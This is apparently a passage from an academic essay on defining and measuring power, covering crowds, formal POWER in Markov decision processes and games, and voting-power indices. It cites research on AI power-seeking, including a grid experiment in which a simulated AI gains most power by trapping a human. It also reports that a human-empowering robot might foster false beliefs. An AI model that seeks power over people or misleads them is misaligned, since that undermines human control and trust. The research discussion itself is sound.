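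A group can fail the second condition because of what its members expect of each other. Suppose two strangers could stop a traveller from passing through their town, but only by acting together. Each gains 10 if she is stopped and loses 1 by taking part. If both take part, each comes out 9 ahead. If only one does, the traveller gets through and he loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. Each therefore does better by doing whatever he expects the other to do. If each expects the other to stay at home, raising the value of stopping her from 10 to 10,000 would make no difference, because neither would expect his effort to achieve anything. Ingham and Lovett conclude that the strangers would then have no ability to stop her, however much they wanted to.

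Cooperation is easier in the model than in real life. Each stranger knows what the other wants, and both know that neither can leave the work to somebody else. In a crowd, people are usually unsure what the others want, and each may hope that the others will do the work. Ingham and Lovett give the example of strangers in a restaurant who would all prefer a certain customer not to enter. Each might be willing to help block the door, but nobody gets up because nobody expects anyone else to.

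Ingham and Lovett also argue that Simpson's description of the Dalit leaves out what the villagers believe about one another. If each villager thinks the others reject caste, then even if all of them privately came to support it, none would attack, because each would expect no support. But if it is common knowledge that people in the area generally support caste rules and enforce them together, the Dalit is dominated, even if the villagers at the well that day are exceptions. Ingham and Lovett contrast their view with that of Christian List and Laura Valentini, who count every such possibility of joint action as a genuine ability.

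Citizens can meet the same conditions with respect to their government. According to Lovett and Pettit, citizens have the power to resist it if everyone knows that people who protest against abuses can expect others to back them. This condition may not hold where the authorities intimidate people or most people are indifferent to politics. Lovett and Pettit hope it is realistic to expect better of today's democracies.

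Their reply shows that republicans can hold that citizens have power over the state without holding that every crowd has power over every passer-by. It does not show that citizens are harmless, because the meeting places, newspapers and habits of trust that help people resist a government could also help a majority persecute a minority, as long as everyone knew that the others approved. Simpson points out that people in prosperous, stable countries find it hard to imagine how easily crowds turn violent, and calls it "a triumph of governance when this is unlikely". Lovett and Pettit agree. Their remaining dispute with Simpson is partly a factual one about how often groups of ordinary people already have the knowledge they would need.

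### Four restrictions on the beggar

Simpson's argument is stronger than the objection about the beggar because the villagers, whom we imagine changing their minds, are the group whose power we want to know about. We likewise imagine a kind master becoming cruel when we ask about the master's power. In the beggar's case, we imagine the crowd in the square becoming generous, which is a change in the will of people other than the beggar. One could therefore agree with Simpson about crowds and still deny that the beggar has power. We still need to say when help counts as part of an individual's power, and there are at least four possible restrictions.

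We could count only help that is likely. If one person in fifty gives the beggar a pound, he can expect about £20 from the crowd of a thousand, and he is almost certain not to become rich. The coordinator's chance of 0.99 looks like power by comparison. Any threshold between the two would be arbitrary, but we can avoid choosing one by reporting the probability itself. A more serious problem is that help can be likely for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose the townspeople make one beggar rich every year, and today they pay the money into this beggar's account while he is asleep. He was very likely to become rich, but he did not have the power to make it happen.

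Requiring the helpers to be organised does not explain why the beggar lacks power. If the people in the square belonged to an organised charity, they would be a capable team and could make him rich whenever they wanted, but the power would be theirs, not his. Organisation is not always necessary either. A thousand strangers could enrich the beggar without ever speaking to one another, because each can give separately. By contrast, a coordinator and a specialist who have to lift a beam together must at least arrive at the same time.

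Help is robust if it would survive changes in what the helpers want. Requiring it to survive every possible change would be the same as requiring guaranteed power, and the coordinator would score 0. A weaker requirement is that the agent could still succeed if any one helper refused. When both specialists are willing, the coordinator meets this requirement and neither specialist does. But a beggar with a thousand generous admirers would also meet it, even if a single rumour could turn them all against him.

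Ingham and Lovett disregard a possible change in someone's preferences if the new preference is ignorable, meaning that nothing significant would change if it became common knowledge that the person did not have it. A man could lock his flatmate in if he were willing to go to prison for it, but everyone already behaves as though he is not, so that preference is ignorable. By contrast, suppose the law lets a husband forbid his wife to take a job. Even if she is certain he never would, employers who are less sure may not offer her one. They would act differently if everyone knew he would never forbid it, so a possible preference for forbidding it is not ignorable.

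We could apply the same idea to helpers. A specialist who would lose his house by breaking his contract would stay away only if he had a preference that everyone can ignore. A friend who comes as a favour might stay away merely because he was annoyed. The coordinator can rely more on the specialist's help, but the friend's help gets the roof mended just as well. If all power had to be robust, we would also have to say that the prophet whose admirers serve her for joy has none. It makes more sense to treat robustness as a separate fact about how easily someone could lose the power she has.

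The most promising restriction is that the agent must be able to obtain the outcome by some action of her own. The coordinator can do so by picking up the telephone. An ordinary beggar has no comparable action, but a beggar who could tell a story so moving that the crowd gave him all its money would have the power to become rich, even if he never told it. The action must make a difference to the outcome, which excludes a beggar who receives his money while asleep. The action does not have to persuade the helpers. If a specialist is already keen to help, the coordinator only has to do her own part.

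The agent must also know what to do. If the crowd would give everything to a man who sang a certain forgotten hymn, but the beggar has never heard of it, he is in the same position as the thief who does not know the combination. Some actions are also too remote from the agent's situation to count. Balzer (1992), in *Game Theory and Power Theory*, says that game theorists normally give a player more alternatives than he actually considers but fewer than are physically possible, because his social and institutional setting limits them. Deciding which alternatives to include takes judgment. The beggar is physically able to climb onto the stage and make a speech, but whether he could consider doing so depends on how beggars who do it are treated.

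Likelihood then measures how much power the agent has. The coordinator's power to finish the job is the highest chance of success she can give herself by an action she knows about. With two specialists who each come half the time, her power is 0.75. If neither comes unless she calls, and she has lost their numbers, her power is 0.

Any such figure also depends on how much time she has, so a measure of power has to state a deadline. If she has to finish today, she can call each specialist once. If she has until tomorrow and they decide afresh each day, she fails only if all four answers are refusals, so her chance rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. Even the beggar might have some small chance of becoming rich if he had ten years to found a church and persuade its members to give him their savings.

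## Averaging over goals in games with several agents

The coordinator's score of 0.75 measures her power over one outcome, the completion of the job. When people call a president powerful, they usually mean that she would have a good chance of getting whatever she happened to want. One way to measure this broader kind of power is to list the goals an agent might have, work out how well she could do at each, and take the average.

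### One agent with many possible goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and calls its formal version POWER. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with most goals she might have, while someone in handcuffs has little power because she can do little to achieve any of those goals.

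The measure applies to an agent in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting over time. The world is in one of a finite number of states, such as the positions of a counter on a board. At each step the agent receives a reward that depends on the current state and chooses an action that leads to the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A goal assigns a reward to every state. Later rewards count for less, so a reward one step away is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

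For a goal R, let V(s, R) be the highest total of discounted rewards that the agent can expect if she starts in state s. Her POWER in s is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, R) − R(s)],

where E is the average over her possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where she starts. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, so an agent who could collect a reward of 1 at every future step, whatever her goal, would have a POWER of 1.

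Suppose the reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a state she can never leave gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. If she can either stay or move permanently to one other state, she will choose the better one. The larger of two such rewards is 2/3 on average, so her POWER is 2/3. With n states to choose from, her POWER is n/(n + 1), so each new option adds less than the one before.

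The agent in this example learns her goal before she chooses. If she had to choose first, a second option would not help her, and her average reward would stay at 1/2. The formula therefore finds the best course of action for each goal before averaging over the goals. For an agent who acts only once, POWER is the highest reward that any of her actions would bring, averaged over her possible goals.

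### Several players

Other people appear in this model only as part of the world that the agent acts on. In 2021, Stavrianos extended the measure to several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, under Turner's supervision. His first example is a team working on a project. You will do as well as anyone could if your teammates carry out all your instructions, and very badly if they sabotage your work. Most teams are somewhere in between, because teammates have their own goals, which partly agree with yours.

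Turner wrote in the discussion below the post that he had first considered assuming everyone else would work against whatever goal the agent had. That assumption would have produced a measure close to guaranteed power and given the coordinator a score of zero. The definition he and Stavrianos settled on takes the other players' behaviour as given and measures how well the agent could do in response.

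The setting is a Bayesian game, in which players may have private information. Chance assigns each player a type, which determines how much reward the player gets from each outcome and so amounts to a goal. Players know their own types and the probability of every combination of types, and they choose their actions simultaneously. A player's strategy specifies what she will do for each type she might have, and it may include random choices. A strategy profile lists one strategy for every player.

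Take a strategy profile σ. Player i has type tᵢ, chooses action aᵢ and receives reward rᵢ. Her POWER is

POWERᵢ(σ) = E over tᵢ of [max over aᵢ of E(rᵢ given tᵢ and aᵢ)].

She doesn't know the other players' types or the actions they take under σ, so the inner average is taken over both, given her own type. Her own strategy doesn't affect her POWER, because the formula replaces it with the best action for each of her types.

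### When one player's gain is another's loss

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Chess is an example if a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw 1/2. Stavrianos proved that in such a game the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum is exactly c if and only if the strategy profile is an equilibrium, meaning that no player of any type could do better by changing only her own action.

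The proof compares what players could get with what they do get. Let Uᵢ(σ) be the reward that player i expects if everyone, including her, follows σ. For each of her types, the best available action brings at least as much as the action she takes under σ. Averaging over her types gives

POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ).

Adding up these inequalities for all the players gives

Σ POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ Σ Uᵢ(σ) = c.

The last step holds because the rewards add up to c in every outcome, so the expected rewards also add up to c. No player's POWER can be less than her expected reward, so the players' POWERs add up to c only if POWERᵢ(σ) = Uᵢ(σ) for every player. That happens exactly when every player chooses a best action for each type she might have, that is, when the players are in equilibrium.

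In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show a coin. Ann gets 1 if the coins match, Ben gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so c is 1. Each has only one goal. If both are certain to show heads, Ann wins and has a POWER of 1. Ben loses, but he could have won by showing tails, so his POWER is also 1 and the total is 2. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, each wins half the time and could not do better by playing differently. Each then has a POWER of 1/2, so the total is 1, as the theorem requires at equilibrium.

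The total is higher when both show heads because Ben is making a mistake. Ann gains from the mistake and Ben could gain by correcting it, so the same point counts towards the POWER of both. A smaller mistake raises the total by less. If Ann still chooses at random and Ben shows heads 70 per cent of the time, her POWER is 0.7 and his is 0.5. When Ben learns to show heads and tails equally often, his POWER stays at 0.5 and hers falls to 0.5.

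A reader of the post complained that the result was obvious, since not everyone can win a constant-sum game. Turner replied that he had not believed it at first because he had expected the total to be the same for every strategy profile. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as players become more capable and make fewer mistakes. But the theorem covers only games in which the players as a group cannot gain from cooperating, and coordinators usually work with people who can gain from it.

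### When the players want the same thing

Suppose we change the rules so that Ann and Ben both get 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. If both are certain to show heads, each has a POWER of 1 and the total is again 2, but this time they both get 1. If both choose at random, each has a POWER of 1/2. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. The total at equilibrium can therefore be either 1 or 2.

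Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the sum of the most POWER each could have. In this game, that is true if Ann and Ben settle on the same side of the coin, but not if they choose at random. They want the same thing in both cases, but to have all the POWER they could have, they must also be able to predict each other.

The rivals and the partners both have a total POWER of 2 when they show heads, though only one of the rivals can win. Adding up POWER therefore does not show what a group can achieve. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that this holds even among friends, using the example of a group ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. Given how the others are disposed to behave,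 each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Yet if one asked for olives while another asked for no olives, one of them would have to be disappointed.

### The coordinator before she knows the job

Suppose the coordinator has a client tomorrow, but doesn't yet know what he wants. He is equally likely to want his roof mended or his boiler replaced. She can mend the roof only with a roofer, who will turn up with probability 0.9, and replace the boiler only with a heating engineer, who will turn up with probability 0.5. We give her a reward of 1 if the client gets what he wants and 0 if he doesn't. Whatever he wants, her best action is to do her own part, so her POWER is

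½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7.

This is the best chance of success she can give herself, as in the single-goal example, but averaged over the two goals she might have. The calculation would be the same if one specialist did both kinds of work but was keener on roofs than on boilers.

However, the players in Stavrianos's game all move at once, so nobody can respond to a request. The roofer must turn up with probability 0.9 without hearing from her. If both specialists stay at home unless she calls them, the game as published cannot represent her main source of power. Stavrianos says he and Turner plan to extend the definition to games with many steps.

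In game theory, a standard way to turn a game with several steps into one with a single step is to let the players choose complete plans in advance. The roofer could choose the plan "come if the coordinator rings". If he chooses it with probability 0.9 and the engineer chooses a similar plan with probability 0.5, the coordinator's POWER is again 0.7, because her best plan is to ring whichever specialist the job needs.

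This gives one figure for the whole game, but her power changes as the day approaches. Suppose the specialists tell her the evening before whether they would come if she needed them. If the roofer says yes and the engineer says no, her POWER falls to 0.5, because she will succeed only if the client wants his roof mended. If both say yes, it rises to 1. A full extension would give her POWER at every point in the game, as Turner's original measure does for a single agent.

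### A simulated human and a simulated AI system

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, describe experiments by researchers at the company Gladstone AI in which two agents moved around a grid of squares over many steps. One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI system, although both were simple learning programs. Each agent's goal assigned a random reward to every combination of the two agents' positions.

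The researchers trained the human first. For each of many goals, she learned the best way to act while the AI moved at random. They then froze what she had learned and let the AI learn its best response for every pair of goals. They chose this order because they assumed a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed by comparison. The order also meant they didn't have to choose between several equilibria.

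They calculated the AI's POWER from its best responses, but the human's from the rewards she earned by keeping her old habits after the AI had adapted to them. Her figure therefore measures how well she would do without adapting in return, whereas Stavrianos's definition would give the best she could do.

The researchers also varied how closely the two agents' goals agreed, by changing the probability that both had the same random goal rather than unrelated ones. When the goals were always the same, the two had equal POWER in every position on a nine-square grid. The human had more POWER when the AI had more room to move, and this helped her slightly more than having room herself. Her POWER was 0.921 with the AI in the centre and herself in a corner, and 0.914 with their places reversed.

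When the goals were unrelated, positions that gave one agent high POWER tended to give the other low POWER, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human had the least POWER when the AI was in the centre. This conflict disappeared only when the correlation between the goals reached roughly 0.2.

Harris then moved the agents to a maze of 31 squares and kept their goals unrelated. At first they could pass through each other. When he stopped them from occupying the same square, the effect depended on how far ahead they looked. Short-sighted agents came into less conflict, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other and so had reason to keep apart. Far-sighted agents came into more conflict. The AI had its highest POWER when it could trap the human in a dead end.

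Harris calls these findings anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. The conflict on the small grid also depends on how the researchers defined the goals. Each agent's random rewards depended on both agents' positions, so where the AI stood affected the human even though she could walk through it. If her rewards had depended only on her own position, the AI would not have affected her. The experiments show that agents with unrelated goals can get in each other's way, but not that they usually do.

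### Measuring power in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure for a robot whose purpose is to increase people's power without guessing what they want. A goal in their model is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as the client's roof getting mended. Let v(g) be the probability that a person would achieve goal g if she had it. Her power in bits is

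W = log₂ Σ v(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all her possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1. In their experiment, Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, so they square each probability.

If a person can choose between k goals and achieve any of them for certain, each term in the sum is 1 and her power is log₂ k. Two goals give her one bit and four give her two. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can give each outcome a probability of only 1/2. Her sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so she has zero bits, while someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one. A person with very little control can have negative power.

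For the coordinator with two possible jobs, the sum is 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06, so she has about 0.08 bits of power. If each specialist came with probability 0.7 instead, her average chance of success would still be 0.7, but the sum would fall to 0.98 and her power to about −0.03 bits. On this measure, one reliable specialist and one unreliable one give her slightly more power than two fairly reliable ones. If both always came, she would have one bit.

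These figures assume that she always makes the right choice, but Heitzig and Potham do not. Their robot predicts how a person would act on each goal from her beliefs about other people, which may come from social norms. It assumes that she sometimes acts out of habit or makes mistakes, and that she expects the robot to do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham include this last assumption to give the robot a reason to make promises, and don't claim that people are this pessimistic. The robot then estimates whether the person would succeed, using its own predictions of what other people will do and its actual plans.

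Suppose the coordinator wrongly believes that the heating engineer never works on Saturdays, so she doesn't ring him. Her chance of replacing a boiler on a Saturday is then zero, and her power in Heitzig and Potham's sense falls to log₂ 0.81, or about −0.30 bits. Her POWER would still be 0.7, because it depends on the best action available to her, whether or not she knows about it. If somebody corrected her mistake, her power in Heitzig and Potham's sense would rise even though the engineer was no more willing to come.

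Having too many options can also lower a person's measured power. Suppose someone with two buttons presses the right one nine times out of ten, and is more likely to go wrong as the number of buttons grows. In Heitzig and Potham's model of human error, she would have the most power with eight buttons. She would have less with twenty, because her mistakes would outweigh the benefit of the extra choices. A coordinator with a very long list of specialists might lose power in a similar way.

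Heitzig and Potham tested the measure on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing which square the human wanted to reach. They describe this as a proof of concept and acknowledge that a robot with this aim might encourage people to hold false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them achieve more. For example, the coordinator might ring the engineer more readily if the robot exaggerated the engineer's reliability.

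### Other people's behaviour

A reader of Stavrianos's post pointed out that his definition creates a new problem, because we can't calculate anyone's POWER without first working out what everyone else will do. Assuming an equilibrium doesn't tell us this when a game has more than one, as when Ann and Ben want their coins to match. The Gladstone AI researchers avoided the problem by making the agents learn in a fixed order, and Heitzig and Potham avoided it by giving people settled beliefs about one another. The resulting figure therefore depends on the chosen learning order or beliefs as well as on the agent's situation.

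People's behaviour also changes in response to what an agent can do. A commenter on Harris's introduction to the experiments gives the example of Fred, who wants to buy a used car. The seller would accept any price from $5,000, and Fred would pay up to $10,000. Fred publicly binds himself to pay no more than $5,000, and the seller gives in. Fred has fewer options but gets a better deal. If we hold the seller's behaviour fixed, giving up options can never raise Fred's POWER. To see what he gained, we have to predict how the seller will respond and recalculate Fred's POWER. Turner mentions a similar case, in which a driver wins a game of chicken by tearing off his steering wheel, and says that he and Stavrianos did not try to cover it.

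Whether people help may also depend on the goal. A minister's civil servants would probably help her build a hospital but not burn one down. If we assumed their usual obedience for every goal she might have, we would overestimate her power. We need a probability of cooperation for each goal, like the separate figures for the roofer and the engineer. Even then, a high average over goals may reflect luck, because others may already be bringing about what she wants.

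### Which goals to count

An agent's POWER depends on goals she doesn't have, which may seem odd. The commenter who described Fred also imagines a machine that is very good at making paperclips and useless for anything else. It would have little POWER, but most people would call it powerful. Harris replies that such a machine would probably begin by gathering resources that help with almost any goal, and use them to make paperclips later. That may be true of the machine, but some human power is narrow. A union organiser who could win any pay dispute, and do nothing else, would be very powerful in her industry. POWER would not capture this, because it measures how wide a range of things an agent can achieve.

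POWER also depends on how probable each goal is. If the coordinator's client is four times as likely to want his roof mended as his boiler replaced, her POWER rises from 0.7 to 0.82, though neither specialist has become more willing. Turner and colleagues acknowledge an extreme version of this problem, in which an agent is certain to want only to be switched off and so has the highest possible POWER when it is switched off. They respond by comparing states under many sets of probabilities at once. A state that offers copies of all another state's options, plus others, has at least as much POWER as that state for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

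Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this depends on how we count states. Suppose we replace the state of being switched off with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters can move around freely inside but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most ways of shuffling the rewards will favour going in. Thorstad accepts the reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but points out that this reply relies on what the agent values and no longer on the number of its options.

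The coordinator has her own version of Dreamland. The table shows what happens if we count mending the roof with red tiles and with grey tiles as separate goals, and if we add the goal of leaving both jobs undone, which she can always achieve by staying at home. Heitzig and Potham's method requires an addition like this, because the list must include at least one goal for every way events could turn out. Each row's average treats all the goals on the list as equally likely.

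| Goals on the list | Average | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, boiler | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Roof, boiler, neither job | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Red roof, grey roof, boiler | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Red roof, grey roof, boiler, neither job | 0.83 | 1.52 |

The coordinator and her specialists are the same in every row, so the figures can help us compare two coordinators only if we use the same list of goals for both.

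### Situations that cannot be ranked

Even an agreed list of goals may not settle who has more power. Suppose a job has four possible results, and the coordinator must choose a crew before she knows what her client will like. A careful crew can rule out any one result, leaving the other three equally likely. A bold crew can raise the probability of any one result to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

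If the client would be happy with any result but one, the careful crew is certain to please him, and the bold crew will please him with probability 5/6. If he would be happy with only one result, the probabilities are 1/3 for the careful crew and 1/2 for the bold crew. So the coordinator has more power with the careful crew if her clients are easy to please, but with the bold crew if they are hard to please.

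Tarsney uses an example of this kind to prove a general result. He supposes that we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. No outcome is more likely than another to be one the agent values, no assignment of values is impossible, and the agent cares which outcome occurs. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can ensure that such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower. For some pairs of situations, which one the agent is more likely to choose depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

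We can still calculate POWER and rank the crews once we decide how likely each kind of client is. If the two kinds are equally likely, both crews give the coordinator a POWER of 2/3, and if easy clients are more common, the careful crew gives her more. But the ranking depends on that information about goals, and someone who expected different clients could reasonably reverse it.

Some comparisons of power do not require information about goals. If an agent can bring about everything in one situation that she can in another, she can do at least as well in the first, whatever she wants. Tarsney counts this as one clear sense of having at least as much power. For example, a coordinator who adds a plumber to her list without losing anyone else's help can still bring about everything she could before, so her POWER cannot fall, whichever goals we average over. But her power in Heitzig and Potham's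 sense could still fall if the longer list made her more likely to ring the wrong person.

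## Dividing a joint achievement among its members

The coordinator's POWER of 0.7 includes work that the roofer and the heating engineer do. If we measured the roofer's power in the same way, one mended roof would count towards both the roofer's power and the coordinator's. Alternatively, we could start with what each possible group can achieve, and then ask how much of it depends on each member.

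A cooperative game assigns every coalition a number, called its worth. The three-person job either gets done or doesn't, so a coalition is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and listing the successful coalitions is enough to define the game. Three people can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. The coordinator succeeds with the first specialist, the second, or both, and the other five coalitions fail.

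A member is pivotal in a coalition that succeeds with her and would fail without her. The coordinator is pivotal in all three successful coalitions. Each specialist is pivotal only when the other is absent, because a coalition of all three can lose one specialist and still succeed. The coordinator therefore has three pivotal positions and each specialist has one. The best-known measures all start from these positions but weight them differently.

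### Orders of arrival

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published an index in 1954 that imagines the members joining one at a time, in random order. At some point a newcomer turns a failing coalition into a successful one. A member's index is the probability that she is that newcomer:

φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)!/n!,

where n is the number of members and the sum covers every coalition that fails but would succeed if i joined. The number of people already in that coalition is s.

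The three people can arrive in six orders. In the two orders where the coordinator comes first, the first specialist to arrive makes the job possible, so each specialist is pivotal in one of them. In the other four, the coordinator is pivotal because at least one specialist is already there when she arrives. The index is therefore 2/3 for the coordinator and 1/6 for each specialist.

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) distinguishes power as influence over a decision from power as an expected share of a prize. Shapley and Shubik had the second in mind. If a client pays £1,200 for the roof, their index would give the coordinator £800 and each specialist £200. The coordinator might get more by bargaining. If one specialist asks for £200, the other can offer to come for £150, and they may keep undercutting each other until they earn almost nothing. The index is an average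 over orders of arrival and does not predict how such a negotiation would end.

### Random coalitions

Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, had already proposed a measure of influence in 1946, when he was thinking about how to distribute votes in a world assembly. He assumed that every member votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the rest. For the job, this means that each person takes part with probability 1/2. A member's power is then the probability that the others leave her in a pivotal position:

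βᵢ = hᵢ/2ⁿ⁻¹,

where hᵢ is the number of coalitions in which she is pivotal. (Penrose at first used half this figure and doubled it in 1952.) The coordinator scores 3/4 and each specialist 1/4.

We can get the same numbers by comparing the chance of success with and without each person, much as Dahl compared the probabilities of a response. The job gets done with probability 3/4 if the coordinator takes part and cannot be done otherwise. If a specialist takes part, it gets done whenever the coordinator comes, which has probability 1/2. If the specialist stays at home, it still gets done if the other two both come, which has probability 1/4. The specialist therefore adds only 1/4.

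Researchers largely forgot Penrose's work. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in 1965, after the Supreme Court had ruled that citizens' votes should count equally as far as possible. Researchers often divide each member's score by the sum of all members' scores to get the normalised Banzhaf index, which is 3/5 for the coordinator and 1/5 for each specialist.

Shapley and Shubik's figures differ because they give a coalition of all three people twice the weight of a pair, whereas Penrose weights them equally. The Shapley–Shubik index also always adds up to 1 across the members, so it cannot show that everyone has become weaker. Suppose any two of three people can push a car, but it is then loaded with bricks so that all three are needed. Each person's Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/3, while their Penrose measure falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover make the same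 complaint about committees that switch from majority rule to unanimity.

### The power of the group to act

The sociologist James Coleman thought that most collective decisions give the winners no prize to divide. According to Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, he reasoned that a new law or public service usually has fixed consequences for everyone. He also objected to considering the order in which members join a group, so his *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) counts each possible group once.

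His first measure is about the group as a whole. If w of the 2ⁿ coalitions succeed, the group's power to act is

A = w/2ⁿ.

For the job, A is 3/8. It would be 1/8 if the job required all three people and 7/8 if any one of them could do it alone. Coleman found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council had left it nearly unable to act from the start, and that adding members had made it even less able to act.

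He then separated a member's power to prevent action from her power to initiate it:

Pᵢ = hᵢ/w and Iᵢ = hᵢ/(2ⁿ − w).

A member's power to prevent is the proportion of successful coalitions that would fail if she withdrew. Her power to initiate is the proportion of failing coalitions that would succeed if she joined. The coordinator's power to prevent the job is 1, because no coalition can do it without her, but her power to initiate it is only 3/5, because she needs at least one of the two specialists. Each specialist has a power to prevent of 1/3 and a power to initiate of 1/5.

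The two powers can differ much more than this. If several farmers live beside a stream, any one of them can pollute it, so each has a power of 1 to initiate pollution and almost none to prevent it. The United States is in the opposite position at the International Monetary Fund, where it can veto certain important decisions but may be unable to get them passed. Penrose's measure is the harmonic mean of the two powers, a kind of average, so it does not show the difference between them. The coordinator's 3/4, for example, is the harmonic mean of 1 and 3/5.

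*The Coleman-Shapley-Index* divides a group's power to act among its members, which Coleman did not do. It assumes that each person is interested in the job with probability 1/2 and that those interested arrive in random order. The person whose arrival makes the job possible gets the credit. If those interested cannot do the job, nobody gets credit. This divides the group's power to act, 3/8, into 5/24 for the coordinator and 1/12 for each specialist.

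| Measure | Coordinator | Each specialist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Penrose | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Coleman, to prevent | 1 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Coleman, to initiate | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Coleman–Shapley | 5/24 | 1/12 | 3/8 |

Coleman's power to initiate has the same values as the normalised Banzhaf index here only because the job happens to have as many failing coalitions as pivotal positions, five of each.

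The coordinator scores higher than a specialist in every row, but how much higher depends on the question. For someone who wants the job stopped, the relevant measure is the power to prevent it, which is three times as great for her as for a specialist. Someone who wants to know how the fee might be shared could start with Shapley and Shubik's measure, which gives her four times a specialist's power.

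### A quarrel that seems to pay

Suppose the specialists refuse to work together, so that nothing gets done if both turn up. Now only the two pairs made up of the coordinator and one specialist succeed. The coordinator is pivotal in both pairs and each specialist in one, so there are four pivotal positions instead of five. Each specialist's normalised Banzhaf share rises from 1/5 to 1/4, although neither has gained a pivotal position. The coordinator's share falls from 3/5 to 1/2.

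The political scientist Steven Brams noticed this effect in voting bodies in 1975 and concluded that members may have an incentive to quarrel. Barry called the conclusion "manifestly absurd" and thought it disqualified the indices. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A General Framework for a Class of Quarrels*, think his criticism is mistaken, because a normalised index measures a member's share of the total power, not how much power she has. Members who quarrel can lose power and still gain a larger share if someone else loses more.

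The example shows this. On Penrose's measure, the specialists stay at 1/4 each while the coordinator drops from 3/4 to 1/2. The group's power to act also falls, from 3/8 to 1/4. The specialists' share rises only because the members' total power falls. It is therefore a mistake to read the normalised index as an amount of power, but the example does not refute the index itself. If the specialists care about their standing relative to the coordinator, they may even have a reason to quarrel, as Brams thought.

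However, the calculation leaves out each specialist's new power to ruin the job by joining when the coordinator and the other specialist are already at work. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that when more support can turn success into failure, we should count a member as decisive whenever changing her choice would change the result, in either direction. Each specialist is then decisive in two of the four combinations of the others' choices. His score on Penrose's measure rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the same as the coordinator's, so the paradox returns in a measure that is not a share.

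Abizadeh and Vetta prove that under any reasonable measure of power, a quarrel can increase a member's power. For example, if a boss can do a job alone and an office junior makes no difference to it, any measure should give the junior zero power. But if the two quarrel so badly that the job fails whenever both take part, the junior can ruin it by joining in. Any measure that gives some power to everyone who can affect the result must then give him more than zero. Abizadeh and Vetta conclude that the fault lies in this way of modelling a quarrel.

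They prefer a weaker kind of quarrel, in which the two people cannot work together but the group can do without one of them. If both specialists turn up, the coordinator sends one home and the job still gets done. This kind of quarrel changes none of the scores, which seems right because the specialists never needed each other.

Committee members may also fail to work together when they vote no. Suppose a chair needs the support of at least one of two colleagues. If a quarrel stops the colleagues from voting together on either side, they can no longer block a proposal, so the chair decides everything and their power falls to zero. Abizadeh and Vetta prove that with quarrels of this weaker kind, a quarreller's power never rises under either Penrose's measure or the Shapley–Shubik index.

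Their argument vindicates the measures, but I would not call the stronger quarrel unrealistic, because some people do ruin a job by joining it. However, a specialist who wants the roof mended has no use for the power to spoil the work. When we measure his power to get the job done, we should leave out the positions in which his arrival ruins it.

### When nobody is pivotal

In Abizadeh's example, any two of three assassins can kill their victim by pushing a car over a cliff. Penrose's measure gives each assassin 1/2, because he is pivotal whenever exactly one of the other two pushes. When all three push, nobody is pivotal, so that case adds nothing to anyone's score, even though the victim is then most certain to die.

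The problem is worse if people regularly act together. Suppose a committee of seven decides by majority, and the same five members always outvote the other two. If one of the five changed sides, the remaining four would still win, so nobody is ever pivotal. If we calculate each member's chance of being pivotal from how the members actually vote, the five who always get their way score zero, the same as the two who always lose.

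The measure is meant to show how likely each person is to make a difference, and none of the five does, so it is a poor guide to who is responsible for what the committee does. Under the necessary-element test that Abizadeh uses, a vote is a partial cause of the result, or partially efficacious, if it is a necessary element of a set of votes that was enough to produce it. Five sets of four votes were enough, and each of the five votes is a necessary element of four of them, while the two opponents' votes belong to none.

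### A recursive measure

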